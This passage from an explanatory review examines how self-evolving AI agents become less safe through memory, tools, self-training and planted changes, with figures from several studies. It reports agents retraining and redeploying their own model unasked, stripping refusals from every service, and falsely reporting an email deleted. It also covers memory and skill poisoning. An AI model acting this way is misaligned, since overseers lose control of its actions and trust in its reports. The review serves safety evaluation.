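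Shao and colleagues studied changes to a model's weights by testing systems that generate their own training data. In Absolute-Zero, for example, a model sets itself programming problems and learns by solving them. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe, even when the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks tailored to its recent failures, avoided phishing websites before training but clicked on them afterwards.

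These results don't show that the models became less safe because they chose their own lessons. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey that draws on 683 papers, that safety can also erode when developers do the fine-tuning. A control model given the same amount of training on material chosen by people would help to show whether self-chosen lessons were the cause. Some of the Absolute-Zero models also started from "base" models, which have not had the usual training in following instructions and refusing harmful ones, so they started out less cautious than the model behind a typical assistant.

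The experiments on tools give less clear evidence of change. In each of 25 cases, an agent could write a small tool for an innocent task, such as unpacking an archive, and then faced a similar task with a security risk, such as an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of cases, and in 31.0% the agent used a sound tool carelessly. There is no baseline from before the agents wrote their tools, and an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake.

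Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. This is a serious weakness in an assistant that picks up tools from the internet, but the danger comes from an attacker rather than from drift.

### Sudden and gradual change

The rewarded shortcuts in the table come from 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, Shao and colleagues wrote a history in which a convenient action had earned good feedback, then gave the agent a new request where the same action would be wrong. In a medical case, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user who had been shot to stay calm and breathe deeply. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible of the seven models and GPT-5 the least.

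None of the seven acted unsafely without the histories, so the memories caused the failures. But the researchers had written those memories for the purpose. They then simulated 100 rounds of customer service with another model, Qwen2.5-72B, to see whether similar memories could arise through use, and gave the agent ten test requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, according to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then treated refunds as the way to earn good ratings.

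Each check used only ten requests, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but a tester who stopped at round 50 would have passed this agent. By contrast, the Absolute-Zero models, whose weights change during self-training, became less safe gradually. Shao and colleagues tested two of them every ten steps over 200 steps. Occasional checks may be enough to catch a gradual decline, but a change in memory calls for a check after any unusual event, such as a complaint or an exception to a rule.

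### Reminders help, but not enough

Most of the remedies were short instructions. Telling agents to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%. An instruction to consider safety when choosing among answers made little difference to the evolved workflow. For one Absolute-Zero model, extra safety training raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The largest gain was in spotting malicious software projects, where a direct instruction to refuse unsafe ones raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%.

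A self-modifying assistant may also edit its own instructions, so the tester should check that the reminder is still there at the end of the stream.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined memory and tools again in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report on risks from newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They found that agents still exploited shortcuts from memory and reused unsafe tools at rates too high to ignore, and that explicit safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Several of them had also worked on the 2025 study, so the report is more a follow-up than an independent check.

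In the same report, Liu and colleagues followed OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where the agents could absorb other agents' posts and change their own behaviour. The researchers cautiously concluded that this interaction may not make the agents less safe. This counts against the idea that any accumulation of experience does harm, though a social network is a poor test of how an assistant would change over a month of paying invoices.

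### Bad memories and biased feedback

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for memory alone. In each of 108 cases, an agent answers three rounds of related questions about a subject such as health, money or privacy, using a pool of correct and misleading memories. A typical misleading memory records that a medicine cured a headache but leaves out who shouldn't take it, and few are plainly false. The agent's answers join the pool after each round. In one version, a simulated user also criticises careful answers and praises risky shortcuts.

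A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. These are some of the results, as percentages of answers:

| Model | Round 1, no feedback | Round 3, no feedback | Round 3, biased feedback | The same, with a safety prompt | The same, with a prompt and a correction tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 85.2 | 89.8 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 84.2 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 72.3 | 41.7 |
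| Qwen3-235B | 76.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 53.7 | 26.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 62.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.0 | 81.0 | 90.0 | 65.0 | 49.0 |

In round 1, before the agents had saved anything, at least three quarters of their answers were already unsafe because of the memories the researchers had supplied. Without biased feedback, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed over the next two rounds, and it fell slightly for three of the five models. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that agents rely on bad memories they are given than that their memories get worse over time.

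Comparing round 3 answers with and without biased feedback is a fairer measure of drift, because the questions are the same. Biased feedback raised the share of unsafe answers by 4.6 to 9.0 percentage points. The effect is modest for two rounds of feedback, but an owner may give feedback every day for months.

The percentages also depend on a broad definition of unsafe, which covers answers that encourage the risk in question, contain a factual error, or sound too confident. Xie and colleagues reworded the questions to be persuasive, for instance by adding time pressure. Less persuasive questions would probably produce lower figures.

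As a control, Xie and colleagues had agents do the tasks with no memory, and the agents were significantly safer. This suggests that the models could generally choose the safe answer and that the memories led them to choose another. But removing all the memories can't show whether the misleading entries alone were responsible. Testing this would require comparing the mixed pool with one of the same size containing only correct entries. If the misleading entries were responsible, an owner might be able to remove them instead of switching the memory off.

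The correction tool, which lets an agent amend its memories, helped some models far more than a safety prompt alone did. It helped much less in a second set of 83 cases, where the memories were records of past procedures and the risks came from what tools returned, such as search results containing someone else's private details. An invoice assistant's skills are mostly procedures of this kind. With biased feedback in these cases, the prompt and tool together lowered the round 3 figures for these five models by only four to ten points, and more than 80% of runs remained unsafe.

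### An agent that replaced its own model

While a drift in memory affects one assistant, a change to a language model affects everything that runs on it, as the security lab Irregular found in September 2026. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one openly available model powered both a coding agent and an application on the same system that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain requests into "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented, and at first it got every held-out query wrong.

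TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* identifies the model as one of Alibaba's Qwen series. The agent was told that users were reporting wrong answers to kelp queries and that it should make sure the application handled them. It had full command-line access, including to the model's weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. The agent decided that the model was the problem, retrained it without being told to train anything, and installed the new version. Future instances of the agent also ran on the new model.

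Whether agents did this depended on their surroundings:

- Access to the weights and training tools made them more likely to propose retraining.
- An obvious way to repair the application's own code made it less likely.
- More capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it.

Agents proposed replacing the model more reliably than they completed the whole replacement. The experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to a new model. It doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, because the set-up made retraining a sensible choice. The model had never seen the language kelp and had to be taught it somehow, and the agent had the tools to do so.

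Irregular then looked at what else such retraining could change. The researchers placed six invented values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a fake home address, without access to the source. In a separate test, they trained the model to refuse certain questions, then told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The agent retrained the model, which removed the refusal for every service that used it. The agent arguably did what it was told, since the complaint was about refusals, but nobody had decided to remove the restriction, either for that application or for every service.

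A comparison can also fail if the evolving assistant and its control share a self-hosted model. If the evolving assistant retrains that model, the control changes too, and the difference between them shrinks or vanishes. The tester should give each assistant its own model or block changes to the weights and, in either case, record a checksum of the weights at every checkpoint.

### When someone else plants the change

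Attackers can produce larger effects than drift has produced so far. Wang and colleagues found that planting material in OpenClaw's memory, identity files or skills raised the average success rate of attacks from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%. Asking the assistant to wait for approval before changing its memory and identity files blocked most planted changes, but also blocked legitimate updates at nearly the same rate.

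If the invoice assistant stops saving rules, it will resist every false rule and score highly on safety, but its owner will have lost the reason for using it. The tester therefore has to report learning and safety for the same version of the assistant.

Lasting harm can occur without a planted file. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* describes *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to manipulate six OpenClaw agents that could rewrite their own configuration. One agent was asked to delete a confidential email but lacked the right tool. After repeated demands, it reset its whole mail program and reported success, but the email remained on the provider's server. If an agent saves such a report in its memory, later sessions start from a false account of what happened. In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat the study's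 eleven main cases as evidence that such failures occur under realistic conditions, not as an estimate of how common they are.

### From arranged tests to ordinary use

Most of these experiments begin with the dangerous lesson already in place. How often an owner would see the result depends on two quantities. Let q be the chance that ordinary use produces the lesson, h the chance that an assistant with the lesson acts unsafely in a risky situation, and h₀ the same chance without it. The overall chance of an unsafe action in that situation is

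q × h + (1 − q) × h₀

An arranged test sets q to 1 and measures h. In the experiment on rewarded shortcuts, h was about 72% and h₀ was zero. At those rates, about 1.4% of risky situations would end badly if one lineage in fifty picked up such a lesson by itself, and 36% would if half of them did. The experiment is equally consistent with both figures because it didn't measure how often lineages pick up the lesson by themselves.

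The better evidence on whether an assistant becomes less safe as it changes comes from studies with no attacker or biased user. SE-Agent repaired ordinary bugs, AFlow solved small programming problems, Absolute-Zero generated its own exercises, and all three became less safe. The survey by Chen and colleagues also cites a study in which experience from harmless tasks reduced safety in agents that browse the web or act in a simulated physical setting. It is still unclear how common this decline in safety is, because each result covers only a few systems and there is little sign that the studies ran any system's sequence of changes more than once.

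It is also uncertain whether the same drift would matter in an office. The tests of SE-Agent and AFlow measured willingness to write harmful code on request, but an honest owner seldom asks for that. An invoice assistant is more likely to go wrong by skipping a check or sharing a document too widely. An assistant that becomes less cautious about harmful code may also become less careful in office work, but none of these experiments tested that.

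Arranged tests can also understate the danger. They cover risks that the researchers thought of, usually over a short history, whereas the customer-service agent took about 60 rounds to go wrong. The most useful next experiment would probably run many lineages of an office assistant through a month of ordinary tasks, with simulated owners about as impatient as real ones and the same safety tasks throughout. The tester would plant nothing and count how many lineages became less safe. This would provide an estimate of q, and the saved files would show which lessons were responsible.

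### After the unsafe action stops

Chen and colleagues point out that a good final safety score can mean either that an assistant no longer holds a dangerous lesson or that it has had no occasion to use it. They describe a benchmark, SkillMisevo-Bench, that separately records whether an agent has saved an unsafe skill, whether it retrieves the skill later, and whether harm follows in a new session. If the invoice assistant has saved "pay without asking", the tester should count that even if no bank details change during the test.

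Repair is the largest gap the survey identifies. Many studies test whether a safeguard blocks an unsafe action, but few test whether anyone can remove the cause and everything the assistant derived from it. Deleting the note about fast payments might not be enough, because the assistant may already have copied the idea into a skill for paying suppliers, a summary of the owner's preferences and a template that another assistant uses.

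There is equally little evidence on what happens when a repaired assistant starts to modify itself again. OpenClaw's background review could find the owner's thanks in an old transcript and lead the assistant to write the same note again. To test for this, one would remove the note and its copies, confirm that the assistant checks changed bank details, let it work through several more batches with updates switched on, and then send it another email about a new bank account.
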